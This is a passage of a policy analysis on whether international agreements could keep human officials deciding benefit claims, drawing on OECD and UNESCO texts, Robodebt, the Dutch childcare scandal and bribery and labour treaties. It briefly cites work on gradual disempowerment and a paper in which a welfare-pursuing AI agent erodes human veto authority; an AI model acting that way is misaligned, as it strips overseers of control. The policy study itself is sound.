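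The OECD's Digital Policy Committee must report on implementation within five years of a revision and at least every ten years after that, so the next report is due by May 2029. The OECD (2024) assessed the first five years and concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation and that it remained relevant. It also runs an online database where governments can list their AI policies. A finance ministry could learn almost nothing from the reports or the database about whether officials in a rival country still read disability claims.

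### Does any OECD text ask for a human decision?

The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Data Ethics in the Public Sector* comes closest to a commitment to keep human decision-makers. A group of digital government officials completed this guidance in 2021. Under it, officials should make sure that decisions needing "unique human insight" into someone's individual, social and economic circumstances, such as eligibility for public services, do not rely solely on automated processes. The decision about the claimant with multiple sclerosis fits this description well.

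The guidance comes from a working group, not the OECD Council, so it carries less political weight than the AI Principles. Its provision on human insight applies only to solely automated decisions. The guidance also says that officials should, where appropriate, oversee decisions that an AI system makes or supports, in proportion to the risk, but it does not define how much oversight is required. It acknowledges that publishing non-binding guidelines, and even adhering to them, does not guarantee that anyone implements them.

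In 2024, the OECD consulted on its *Draft Recommendation on Human-Centred Public Administrative Services*, which covers services including benefit claims. "Human-centred" refers to the person using the service. Under the draft, people should be heard, shown their files, given reasons and offered an effective remedy. Governments should use AI in a "responsible, trustworthy, and ethical manner", but the draft does not require that a person make the decision.

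Most OECD governments already provide these general protections. Of 30 OECD countries surveyed, 28 let people appeal administrative decisions and 27 give them a right to know the reasons, according to the OECD's *Strategies and institutional organisation for public administrative services delivery*.

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers also adopted a non-binding declaration calling for human oversight to prevent or reduce errors when authorities use software to manage, grant or withdraw social benefits (Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s Committee of Ministers adopts declaration on AI-enabled social services*). Here too, an agency could provide the oversight without having an official decide each claim.

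### Do government systems decide or assist?

The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* examined 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government, drawn from desk research, meetings with officials and existing OECD collections. Public services, justice and civic participation supplied the most cases, and policy evaluation, tax administration and civil service reform relatively few. When it published the study in September 2025, the OECD (2025) noted that many projects had not got beyond the pilot phase.

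The study sorts systems by purpose and does not count how many decide and how many assist. The largest category, with 57 per cent of cases, covers automating, streamlining and tailoring services. More usefully, a finer breakdown shows that about 31 per cent of cases aimed to make analytical work more productive and 18 per cent to improve decision-making or the understanding of current conditions, while only 9 per cent aimed to automate mundane tasks.

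Assistance therefore seems more common in this sample, but some of it comes close to deciding. Prosecutors in Buenos Aires use AI to draft decisions, which cut drafting time from an hour to ten minutes. Sweden's employment service uses a tool called BÄR to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work and guide decisions about their support. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court did not accept counsellors' final say in a similar system as proof of human involvement.

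The sample probably also misses many fully automated systems. Tax offices have used rules-based software for years, and officials told the OECD that such tools may now be so ordinary that nobody reports them as AI. The OECD warns against generalising from its cases, which is important here because a low share of full automation among 200 selected projects is weak evidence about the millions of tax assessments that no official reads.

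Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how easily such a system can fall outside a discussion of AI. It calculated welfare debts by averaging people's incomes and issued 470,000 incorrect debt notices without human verification. The study uses the scheme as a warning about AI, but a note in it says that many people would not call the scheme AI.

The OECD's newer *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) is based on a survey of 36 member countries, which did not include Germany or the United States. By December 2024, when the data end, 35 of the 36 used AI somewhere in central government, 31 of them in internal processes and 27 in public services. Governments most commonly used generative AI to support staff, in 20 countries, and the OECD describes them as cautious about letting it make decisions.

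The same survey offers a rough test of what adherence to the AI Principles achieves. All 36 countries had adhered, but only 14 required a risk assessment before an agency started using a system, 12 had internal review committees and 11 audited systems afterwards. According to the country tables, 17 of the 36 have none of these controls. Claimants in those countries may still be protected by binding law. Finland is one of the 17, but its administrative law limits automated decisions by statute, and more tightly than most.

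Only 10 of the 36 countries had measured the effects of even one use of AI, although half said they based adoption on evidence of possible savings. Governments may therefore worry about falling behind without knowing how much anyone has gained. The OECD adds to that worry by warning in its 2025 study that governments that delay may "struggle to ever catch up", although it compares them mainly with the private sector, not with other states.

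### The G20 and UNESCO texts

At their Osaka summit in June 2019, the leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, welcomed AI principles taken from the OECD's. The G20 text reproduces the original five principles, including the phrase "capacity for human determination". The OECD's 2024 revision did not change the G20 text. China and Russia, as G20 members, have therefore endorsed the older and slightly stronger phrase, while the OECD's own members now use "oversight".

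The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in November 2021, has two provisions that come much closer to requiring human decisions. Under the first, "final human determination should apply" where a decision's effects are irreversible or difficult to reverse, or where life and death may be at stake. Under the second, people should be able to make submissions to a designated staff member who can review and correct a decision affecting their rights and freedoms. The second provision expressly covers staff of public institutions.

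The first provision could require an official to decide some refusals from the start, depending on who judges whether the effects are reversible. An agency might call a refused disability benefit reversible because the claimant can appeal, as it might under Canada's impact levels. The second provision amounts to review on request, which the Framework Convention leaves out.

| Text | Who accepted it | Human involvement |
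|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 wording | OECD members and other adherents | Capacity for human determination, as one example of a safeguard |
| OECD AI Principles, 2024 wording | 48 countries and the EU by 2025 | Capacity for human agency and oversight, as one example of a safeguard |
| G20 AI Principles, 2019 | G20 members, including China and Russia | Same as the OECD's 2019 wording |
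| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | 193 states, including China | Final human determination if effects are hard to reverse; a member of staff who can correct decisions |

China gave up little by accepting the UNESCO text. Its own law letting people refuse solely automated decisions had taken effect a few weeks earlier. The Recommendation also rules out using AI for mass surveillance, but Chinese police have continued to use facial recognition on a very large scale. UNESCO's members must report on how they implement its recommendations, but UNESCO cannot penalise a government that ignores one. The United States was not a member in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

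### Is a soft promise worth having?

The international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave the standard defence of soft law in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). Negotiators can finish a soft agreement faster because the exact wording matters less. Governments give up less control by joining, and they can learn how a new problem develops before fixing their obligations. They can also make the agreement binding later. The OECD's binding Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, for example, followed a non-binding recommendation of 1994.

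Experience with AI agreements supports the claim that non-binding commitments can be put in place faster than treaties. The OECD's expert group first met in September 2018, and the OECD Council adopted the principles eight months later. The Council of Europe's expert committee finished its preparatory paper in December 2021, and almost five years later the resulting treaty had one ratification.

The opposing view is that a government that keeps officials in charge only if its rivals do the same needs some assurance about what those rivals are doing. A commitment to do one's best, with a general report every five or ten years, gives it very little. Abbott and Snidal largely accept this, and expect states to prefer binding commitments where cheating brings large gains and is hard to detect. Having an official sign off on a decision in five minutes takes little effort, and from abroad it looks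 much like a careful decision.

The clearest case of OECD influence on binding law is its definition of an AI system. The United States copied the 2019 version almost word for word into its National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. The OECD revised the definition in November 2023. The EU AI Act, which legislators agreed on the following month, uses a nearly identical definition, as does the Framework Convention. The influence probably went both ways, since the OECD changed "real" environments to "physical" ones partly to match other international processes.

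This is evidence that soft law can quickly become binding. But a shared definition spreads easily, because it saves companies and regulators effort and a government gains little by writing its own. Governments have an incentive not to keep human decision-makers, because an agency that lets software refuse claims saves on salaries whatever other countries do. The phrase "human determination" was in the same 2019 document as the definition, and the same governments supported it, but it did not enter the Framework Convention and the OECD has since dropped it.

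The Council of Europe's Framework Convention takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD's non-binding text. Since 2023 that definition has covered only systems that "infer" how to produce their outputs, so the treaty might not protect claimants under a rules-based scheme like Robodebt.

Governments that wanted a binding rule on human decisions could similarly borrow from UNESCO's provision on hard-to-reverse decisions or the OECD's guidance on eligibility for public services. They would still have to negotiate reporting, inspections and consequences for a breach, because neither text provides enough of these to reassure a competitor.

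## When would a shared commitment remove the competitive penalty?

Any government can pass its own law to keep officials in charge, so governments need a reason to negotiate such a rule together. The usual reason is that keeping officials in charge puts a state at a disadvantage against states that automate. An agreement could remove that disadvantage in some circumstances but would be pointless or unnecessary in others.

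### The worry about competing states

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, first released in January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment*, that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. In their view, institutions have served people reasonably well only because they needed people. A government depends on citizens to pay taxes, fight and staff its offices. Once machines do these things better, it has less reason to look after citizens. It also comes under pressure to involve fewer of them in its decisions, and if it resists, it loses ground to states that don't.

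An international agreement might protect a reluctant government from its rivals, but it would not make a government care about citizens it no longer needs.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* that stopping gradual disempowerment would take coordination on an unprecedented scale, because nations and companies compete. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson is more sceptical, asking how strong the competition is and why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost control themselves. Their AI systems, if truthful, would warn them. Davidson finds it much more plausible that a small group keeps its power while everyone else, including people who rely on disability benefits, loses theirs.

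Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios assume AI spreads fairly uniformly and the public stays passive. Countries have different institutions, so they will probably automate at different speeds, and workers and voters will resist. This helps a state that wants to keep its officials, because it faces no competitive penalty against a neighbour that has also kept its own. But uneven automation also means that some rivals will automate early, and the penalty is greatest for a state whose closest competitors do so.

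### Costs that remain whatever other states do

The absolute cost is what a state pays for human decisions whatever other states do. In the earlier example, having an official decide every case took 288,000 more staff hours a year than having officials review cases only on request. At an assumed 40 euros an hour, that is about 11.5 million euros. The agency would pay this even if every government signed the same treaty, and claimants would still wait longer for an answer.

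The competitive penalty is what a state loses to others because they have automated and it hasn't. It is separate from the savings the state forgoes by keeping its officials, but the two are easy to confuse because both appear when a finance ministry compares its own spending with a neighbour's. If the neighbour saves 11.5 million euros by dismissing officials, the first state suffers a competitive penalty only if the neighbour uses the money to gain an advantage over it, such as by attracting its companies or workers.

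A government may also want to automate even if it has no rivals. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that remove human judgement because they treat it as an expensive bottleneck. *The Veto Variable* (2026) derives the same loss of human authority from the behaviour of a single AI agent that pursues human welfare and has no competitors. The second result is theoretical and concerns an AI agent's strategy, not a ministry's budget, but both papers describe causes that an agreement between states would not address.

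According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), people will face strong pressure to hand decisions to AI because the outcomes will often be better, and competition may force companies to replace employees they would rather keep. Similarly, an agreement between governments would help those that want to keep human decision-makers but would be at a competitive disadvantage if they did so alone. It would not remove any such disadvantage for a government that prefers software because it believes software makes better decisions.

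### How a state could lose out

People most often imagine the competitive penalty as lost investment. A company deciding where to build a factory may prefer a country that issues permits in a day to one that takes six months. The evidence that keeping human officials deters investment is indirect, because the speed of permits also depends on staffing and on how many permits the law requires. Investors hardly care who decides disability claims, and a government could give most of them the speed they want by letting software grant simple permits and keeping officials for refusals.

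The argument that a country would lose skilled migrants by keeping human decision-makers is similar but weaker. An engineer with two job offers might choose the country with the faster visa, but salary, language and a partner's career probably matter more. The engineer may also prefer a country where a person would read the file if something went wrong.

The salaries of human officials are the easiest cost to count, but they are mostly an absolute cost. They become a competitive penalty when the taxes that pay for them drive people or companies abroad, and one group of officials accounts for a small part of any tax bill. The savings from using AI instead are also uncertain, because few governments have measured the effects of their AI systems, according to the OECD's survey.

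The security channel has the strongest theory behind it. Political scientists have long argued that rivalry between states pushes them to adopt new technology, because falling behind can threaten their survival. But that argument is about weapons and economic strength. A state that let software direct its air defences might gain a decisive advantage over one that waited for an officer, but processing housing benefit faster would give it no such advantage.

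The penalty is therefore probably small for benefit decisions and larger for permits, visas and border checks. It is largest in defence, which the Framework Convention excludes.

### An invented example with two states

Suppose two similar states must each choose between keeping human decisions and automating. The numbers are invented, and one point can stand for any fixed amount of money or public benefit. Each state values human decisions at V points and gives up 40 points to keep them, whatever the other state does. If only one state keeps them, it also loses 30 points to the state that automates. The table shows a state's result compared with both states automating.

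| This state | The other keeps humans | The other automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps humans | V − 40 | V − 70 |
| Automates | +30 | 0 |

If V is 60, each state gets 20 points if both keep humans. If only one automates, it gets 30 and the other gets −10. If both automate, each gets 0. Whatever the other does, each state does better by automating, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 20. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a binding agreement would solve it.

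If V is 30, two states that both keep humans each get −10. Human decisions are then not worth their absolute cost, whatever the neighbour does. An agreement would bind both states to something neither wants, and they would be right to refuse it.

If V is 90 and the other state keeps its human decision-makers, a state gets 50 by keeping its own and 30 by not keeping them. If the other state doesn't keep its humans, those payoffs fall to 20 and 0. The state will therefore keep its humans even without a treaty, although it would still prefer to avoid the loss of 30 it suffers when the other state doesn't.

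A state acting alone keeps humans only if V is above 70, because automating saves it 40 and improves its position against the other state by 30. Two states acting together compare V only with the 40, because the 30 that one state gains is the other's loss. Agreement therefore changes the outcome only when V is between 40 and 70, a range as wide as the competitive penalty. If the penalty for disability decisions were 5 points instead of 30, the range would shrink to between 40 and 45, and few states would be likely to fall inside it.

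*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) contains a formal model with the same structure, applied to companies. Automating saves a company money, but dismissed workers buy less, and the lost demand hurts all the companies. If there are N companies and the demand loss is ℓ, a company acting alone considers only its own share, ℓ/N, and automates once the saving exceeds that share. Companies deciding together would wait until the saving exceeded ℓ. With ten companies and a loss of 50, a company acting alone would automate once the saving exceeded 5, and the group once it exceeded 50. The gap grows with the number of companies, which suggests that many small states would find restraint harder than two large ones. The parallel is imperfect because dismissing benefits officials in one country has little effect on demand in another.

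### Would the two states cooperate without a treaty?

Governments make this choice repeatedly. Davidson argues that competition over AI is very likely an iterated prisoner's dilemma, which allows stable cooperation because each side can later punish the other for defecting.

In the example with V at 60, suppose that when one state catches the other cheating, it automates the following year and never goes back. Keeping humans brings 20 points every year, while cheating brings 30 once and nothing afterwards. A government gains from cheating only if it values each year's points at less than a third of the previous year's. Few governments are that impatient, so Davidson's argument works well here. With V at 45, keeping humans brings only 5 points a year, and a government would cheat unless it valued each year's points at five-sixths or more of the previous year's.

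The argument also assumes that cheating is detected within a year. With V at 60, a government that discounts each year by a fifth, perhaps because it expects to lose the next election, would cheat if it thought nobody would notice for five years. Cheating could realistically go unnoticed that long if officials stay in place but only sign what the software recommends.

Retaliation is also awkward because a state punishes its neighbour by dismissing its own officials, which it may not be able to reverse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a cycle in which delegating decisions weakens people's ability to make them, which makes further delegation look reasonable. If two states retaliated against each other for a few years, both might have too few experienced officials left to return to the agreement.

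### When mutual assurance is enough

Human decisions may also be worth more when both states keep human decision-makers. For example, if a claimant has worked in both countries, the two agencies need to agree on the employment record, and officials can telephone each other about a missing year. Suppose this adds 15 points for each state only if both keep human decision-makers.

With V at 60, each state now gets 35 if both keep humans and would get 30 by automating while the other keeps them, so neither has a reason to leave the agreement. It is also stable for both to automate, because a state that went back to human decision-makers on its own would get −10 instead of 0. The states no longer need penalties to stop cheating, only confidence that the other will keep its officials.

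On the same figures, if p is the probability that the other state keeps human decision-makers, a state gets 35p − 10(1 − p) on average by keeping its own and 30p by automating. Keeping them is better if p is above two-thirds. A public declaration might give neighbours who trust each other that much confidence, but a state that puts p at one-half will automate.

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) examines a similar problem among companies, each of which finds automation more attractive if it expects the others to automate. Under the model's conditions, the companies settle on the "risk-dominant" action, the one that is better if the others are equally likely to automate or not. In the two-state example that action is automation, so both states could end up automating even though both would prefer that they keep humans. If the shared benefit were above 20 points instead of 15, keeping humans would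 be risk-dominant. Joint training for officials or recognition of each other's decisions might therefore achieve as much as a stricter treaty, by raising the shared benefit.

### When outsiders take part of the gain

Most states have more than one competitor. In the version without the shared benefit, suppose that half of the 30 points goes to countries outside the agreement, which automate. If both members keep humans, neither loses anything to the other, but each still loses 15 points to the outsiders. Membership is then worth V − 55, so a state gains from joining only if V is above 55. A state with V at 60 gains 5 points from the agreement instead of 20, and a state with V at 50 is better off staying out.

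If outsiders took the whole 30, members would lose as much with an agreement as without one. The agreement therefore has to include the countries to which a state would lose investment or workers, and these differ between the two. A small European state, for example, might lose factories to its neighbours and engineers to the United States.

### What are human decisions worth?

The example assumes a value for V, but nobody has measured it. V includes the mistakes that officials catch, the opportunity to be heard by someone who can change the result, the trust people place in the decision, and the chance of avoiding a disaster. Two governments have already faced serious consequences for processing benefit cases in bulk with too little attention to the individual.

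Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported every two weeks with their yearly income from tax records. As ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains, the welfare department divided the yearly figure by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result didn't match. Suppose someone earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The average is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the software would raise a debt as if the person had hidden 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The method was least accurate for casual and seasonal workers, whose earnings vary most.

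ACS, Australia's professional association for computing, says 526,000 people received debt notices. *Accountability and justice*, a report calling for a public inquiry before one was set up, estimated that the government raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost 752 million dollars, often through private debt collectors. It later refunded or cancelled the debts.

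The scheme also lost money. The government expected it to save 4.7 billion Australian dollars, but it saved 406 million and cost 971 million, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved 475 million in compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists this in addition to about 112 million that claimants received in 2022. The Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion.

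The software was not solely to blame, because people chose income averaging, and it broke the Social Security Act whether a person or a computer did the calculation. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the inquiry's head, Catherine Holmes, who described public servants going to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings", and dishonesty and collusion to conceal the lack of a legal basis. The ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the appeals tribunal did not stop the scheme. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging in the cases of people who asked for a review, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out, but the department kept using it for everyone else.

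Officials might have made the same error if their managers had told them to average incomes, but more slowly. At three hours a case, 526,000 notices would have taken about a thousand officials a year. That expense might have made ministers reconsider, and some of the officials would have phoned an employer to check. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, a clear path to review, published algorithms and a body to audit automated decisions. None of its 57 recommendations would require an official to make every decision.

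In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, people were involved at more stages. For more than a decade, the tax office used an algorithm to look for suspicious claims and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. According to NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024), the office immediately stopped accused parents' benefits and demanded back everything it had paid them. Parents had almost no way to appeal, and many fell into debt for years.

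The Dutch tax office admitted that it had subjected 11,000 people to extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality, according to DutchNews.nl (2020). The Dutch data protection authority found that the office had unlawfully used nationality in its risk classification. Officials still had to make the final decision on files the software selected, according to BTW Media. This makes the Dutch case closer to the Austrian and German disputes about scores than to Robodebt.

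Those officials enforced harsh rules strictly. The first parliamentary inquiry's report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice*, found that the finance ministry ran the benefit as a "mass process" and rarely looked at individual circumstances, even when a parent had made a purely administrative mistake. It traces a growing focus on fraud back to 2009. Judges also failed to protect the parents. A second inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government had acted illegally and that politicians and the press had stirred up alarm about fraud (DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024)). Requiring a person to sign each decision would have changed little, because people were already signing them.

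By January 2024, 68,376 people had come forward, and the authorities had recognised 33,335 as victims after a brief check, each entitled to 30,000 euros (DutchNews.nl (2024)). The government had also taken on 887 million euros of parents' debts. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 recipients had not been victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At 30,000 euros each, their compensation comes to at least 600 million euros. DutchNews.nl reported that, according to the broadcaster NOS, compensation could eventually cost 14 billion euros.

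Fourteen billion euros would buy 350 million hours of officials' time at the rate assumed earlier. Before adding that sum to V, a finance ministry would have to multiply it by how much human decisions reduce the risk of such a scandal, and the Dutch officials reduced it very little. V is high when an official has the time, information and authority to depart from the rules' usual result, and close to zero when the official only signs a list.

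### Governments may misjudge the value

A country may not know how often its automated decisions go wrong. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after adjusting for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suspects that efficient agencies handle mistakes internally, so the public never hears of them. Those agencies may instead make fewer mistakes, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations. If Niu is right, the governments that automate most smoothly will also underestimate V the most.

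V may also fall for good reasons. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could make government both more capable and easier to scrutinise, for instance if agencies kept a detailed file on each system for auditors. Davidson thinks that refusing to hand decisions to well-designed AI could be a grave mistake, because people can be so selfish and incompetent. If better software reduced V from 60 to 35, states would be right to end an agreement that had once served them well. Without a review date, the treaty could keep people waiting months for decisions that a machine would make better.

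The example also assumes that a government counts everything its citizens value. The ministers behind Robodebt could claim the projected savings in their budgets, while welfare recipients bore most of the harm until the courts intervened. If citizens value human decisions at 60 but their government counts only half of that, it will behave as if V were 30 and refuse to join. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that the gap between what citizens value and what their government counts will widen as states come to depend less on their citizens. Elections, lawsuits and strikes can narrow the gap, and they work on each government separately.

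Sometimes a state can avoid the problem by making human decisions cheaper. In the earlier example, having officials decide only refusals cut their hours by 60 per cent, which would reduce the absolute cost from 40 points to 16. Suppose that the state values this narrower rule at 50 instead of 60, because officials no longer catch mistaken grants, and that the competitive penalty stays at 30. The total cost would then be 46 points, less than the rule's value of 50, so the state would keep officials for refusals even if its neighbour automated everything.

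## What happened when states made earlier agreements against undercutting?

In the two-state example, an agreement helps a government that would accept the expense of a standard but not the added loss of falling behind its rivals. Governments have made this argument about working conditions, bribery and company taxes for more than a century. Many states joined the labour agreement, but it changed little that researchers can measure. The bribery agreement restrained companies from member states and gave an opening to companies from other states. The tax agreement lets its members act against outsiders, but the United States has won an exemption for its companies.

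### Labour standards since 1919

The International Labour Organization (ILO) began as part of the peace treaty with Germany after the First World War. The preamble to the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* gives several reasons for common labour standards, including the competitive concern that "the failure of any nation to adopt humane conditions of labour is an obstacle" to others that want to improve theirs. A country that shortened its working day in 1919 made its cloth and coal more expensive, and buyers could turn to a country that hadn't. Oxford Public International Law notes that the founders also believed lasting peace depended on social justice.

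The ILO adopts conventions on subjects such as forced labour, child labour and trade-union rights, but each convention binds only the countries that ratify it. A government can therefore wait for its rivals to ratify first. In 1927 France ratified the 1919 convention on the eight-hour day on condition that Germany and Britain also ratified it, which Britain never did.

*Why do states commit to international labor standards?* (Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi 2014) tested whether governments generally behave like this. It compared each government's decisions to ratify the ILO's core conventions between 1948 and 2009 with the decisions of other governments, giving more weight to the countries that matter most to that government. One theory is that these are its trade rivals, because it risks less competitive disadvantage if they ratify too. Another is that they are its friends, whose behaviour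 shows what a respectable state does. The study found support for both theories. Competitors' ratifications do seem to make it easier for a government to commit itself, as the preamble's drafters expected.

But ratifying a convention is much easier than keeping to it. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, followed 135 countries over 17 years and found that when other countries cut their labour standards, a country tended to cut its own. The pattern was clearer in enforcement than in the laws themselves. That is to be expected, since a government that wants cheaper labour without a public fight can leave the law alone and employ fewer inspectors.

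A correlation of this kind doesn't prove that countries undercut one another. It could also appear if several countries relaxed enforcement in the same recession, or if they copied each other's improvements. Im and McLaren (2021) built a model in which stronger labour rights can only discourage foreign companies, which should favour a race to the bottom. They still found that globalisation could push standards either way, because stronger rights also move income from the foreign company to local workers, giving a government more to gain from them. In a preliminary look at the data, they found no strong evidence of an effect.

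The evidence on whether the conventions improve conditions is discouraging. *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights* covers seven fundamental conventions between 1981 and 2011 and finds that countries that ratified them tended to respect workers' rights less. The conventions probably didn't cause this, since a government with a poor record has more reason to want the good reputation that ratifying brings. But this pattern would be unlikely if ratification usually led to large improvements.

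Monitoring is the weak point. Governments report regularly on the ILO conventions they have ratified, and independent experts comment on the reports. Menashe's *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced* describes the ILO's reputation as "especially toothless", with enforcement left largely to national bodies and multinational companies. The ILO's constitution allows it to recommend measures against a member that ignores an inquiry's findings, but it has done so only twice, against Myanmar in 2000 and Belarus in 2023.

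### How American companies' complaints led to a bribery treaty

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. Suppose an American and a French company were bidding to build a power station, and the minister in charge wanted a bribe. Only the American managers risked prosecution at home if they paid. Some European countries even let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income.

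American companies complained that they were losing business. Congress kept the law but amended it in 1988 to require the president to negotiate with the other members of the OECD. Talks began the following year, and governments adopted the Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997. It took effect in February 1999. By then the United States had kept the standard for two decades without a treaty, like the state in the two-state example that keeps its human decision-makers without an agreement.

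The treaty included most of the major competitors from the start. The original signatories accounted for 64 per cent of world exports and 85 per cent of foreign direct investment (Jensen and Malesky 2017, *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*). Each member must make it a crime for its companies to bribe officials abroad. A company from a member state therefore risks prosecution at home if it pays bribes in another country, even if that country tolerates them.

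Members monitor each other through a working group at the OECD. In the first phase of reviews they read each country's new laws, and in the second they checked whether the country was applying them properly. The third phase, which began in 2010, dealt with enforcement. Reviewers visited each country and wrote public reports on how it had handled individual cases. A country could not block its own report, because the group can adopt one over a single member's objection. In the report on Australia, reviewers complained that 28 referrals to the federal police had led to prosecutions in only one case.

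The working group cannot fine anyone. Its chair, Drago Kos, admitted in 2015 that countries that care little about their image might not do much. Members still brought 259 foreign-bribery cases between 2005 and 2009 and 641 in the following five years, according to *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026). A few countries did most of the enforcement.

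### What companies in Vietnam admitted

More prosecutions do not show that companies bribe less. Asking companies directly is not much help either, because the treaty gives those from member states a reason to lie. In surveys of foreign investors in Vietnam, the share of companies from member states that refused to answer an ordinary question about bribery rose from about 26 to 33 per cent after the third phase began.

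Jensen and Malesky therefore used a list experiment. Half the companies, chosen at random, saw a list of three harmless ways to speed up their registration, such as hiring a local law firm. The other half saw the same list with an informal payment added. Each company reported only how many it had done, so nobody could tell whether a particular company had paid a bribe. The first group averaged 1.63 activities and the second 1.88, which implies that about 25 per cent had paid.

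The surveys ran from 2010 to 2016 and included 5,689 foreign companies that had entered Vietnam after 2005. Among companies from member states, about 30 per cent of those that registered before 2010 had paid a bribe, and the share was eight percentage points lower among those that registered later. Among companies from non-member states, mostly Taiwan and Singapore, the share rose from 21 to nearly 27 per cent.

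Jensen and Malesky then adjusted for survey year, industry and type of company, and estimated that bribery by members' companies had fallen by 19.3 points relative to bribery by non-members' companies. Of those points, 14.4 came from non-members' companies bribing more, so the estimated fall among members' companies was only about 5 points.

Whether the treaty caused the whole 19-point difference depends on why other companies bribed more. One possible reason is that Vietnam had joined the World Trade Organization in 2007, which gave foreign companies more to bribe for. If members' companies would otherwise have followed the same trend, the treaty prevented a large increase. But if the others bribed more because their competitors had stopped, the comparison exaggerates the treaty's benefit.

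Enforcement at home also seems to matter. Companies from members that had recently investigated or punished at least one foreign bribe reduced their bribery by 22.5 points relative to non-members' companies. Where the home government had done nothing, companies bribed about as often as before. Jensen and Malesky attribute this restraint to reputation, since a company named in a review might lose partners and licences in other member states. The two estimates have standard errors of 9 and 10 points, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Companies in the survey also answered questions about kickbacks on government contracts, which are closer to the original American complaint, but the results were inconclusive.

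### Leakage to companies outside the treaty

Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*, proposed that the rise in bribery among non-members' companies was regulatory leakage, which occurs when a rule reduces a behaviour among those it covers and increases it among those it doesn't. In their model, companies decide whether to enter a market, and whether to do so honestly or by paying a bribe that secures access. Profits shrink as more companies enter. When a treaty makes bribery riskier for some companies, fewer of them enter, which leaves more profit for the rest and makes a bribe a better investment.

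Survey data from Vietnam for 2010 to 2017 fitted this account. *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, a summary by the Duke Center for International Development, reports that bribery by non-members' companies rose enough to offset the fall among members' companies. Chapman and colleagues also found signs that companies under the treaty had moved their bribes to intermediaries, such as local subcontractors that paid the official. The company then had no direct part in the bribe, much as an official who signs a machine's recommendation has little part in the decision.

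Vietnam is only one country, and companies from member and non-member states compete unusually hard there. Crippa and colleagues looked for the same effect worldwide, using 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery between 2000 and 2019. They kept only the 658 cases discovered outside the company's home country, because a government that investigates its own companies more vigorously will also uncover more bribes. They compared countries that had entered the third phase of reviews with countries that had not yet done so or had never joined the agreement.

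Six years after a country entered the third phase, its companies' bribery had fallen by about one case a year relative to the comparison group. That fall was about 135 per cent of the average before the third phase, which was 0.74 cases a year. To estimate how much of the difference came from each group, Crippa and colleagues measured how much the two groups' companies competed in each market. Leakage should be absent where they hardly competed.

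| Competition with companies from the comparison group | Relative fall in bribery | Part due to regulated companies bribing less | Part due to others bribing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third of markets | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Middle third | 143% | 100% | 43% |
| Highest third | 286% | 100% | 186% |

The percentages are relative to the average number of cases for a pair of countries not under third-phase enforcement. In the markets with the most competition, the treaty therefore seems to have caused almost twice as much bribery as it prevented. This calculation assumes that regulated companies cut their bribery equally everywhere. They may have complied less where they had more to lose, or more where rivals were watching, and either would change the result. But the relative fall grows with competition, which is hard to explain without some leakage.

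Companies from member countries also gave up some business. In a separate study of 3,871 companies between 2006 and 2011, Crippa found that those covered by the treaty were less likely to invest in very corrupt countries. American companies were at less of a disadvantage than before, because their main rivals were now under the same rule, but companies from all member countries were still at a disadvantage against those from outside the treaty.

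### The American pause of 2025

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcing the 1977 law, saying it put American companies at a disadvantage, the same complaint the treaty was supposed to settle. Arnold & Porter's *President Trump Presses Pause on FCPA Enforcement* (2025) reminded companies that bribery was still a crime. In June 2025 the Justice Department replaced the pause with guidelines that prioritised cases involving drug cartels, national security or harm to identifiable American companies.

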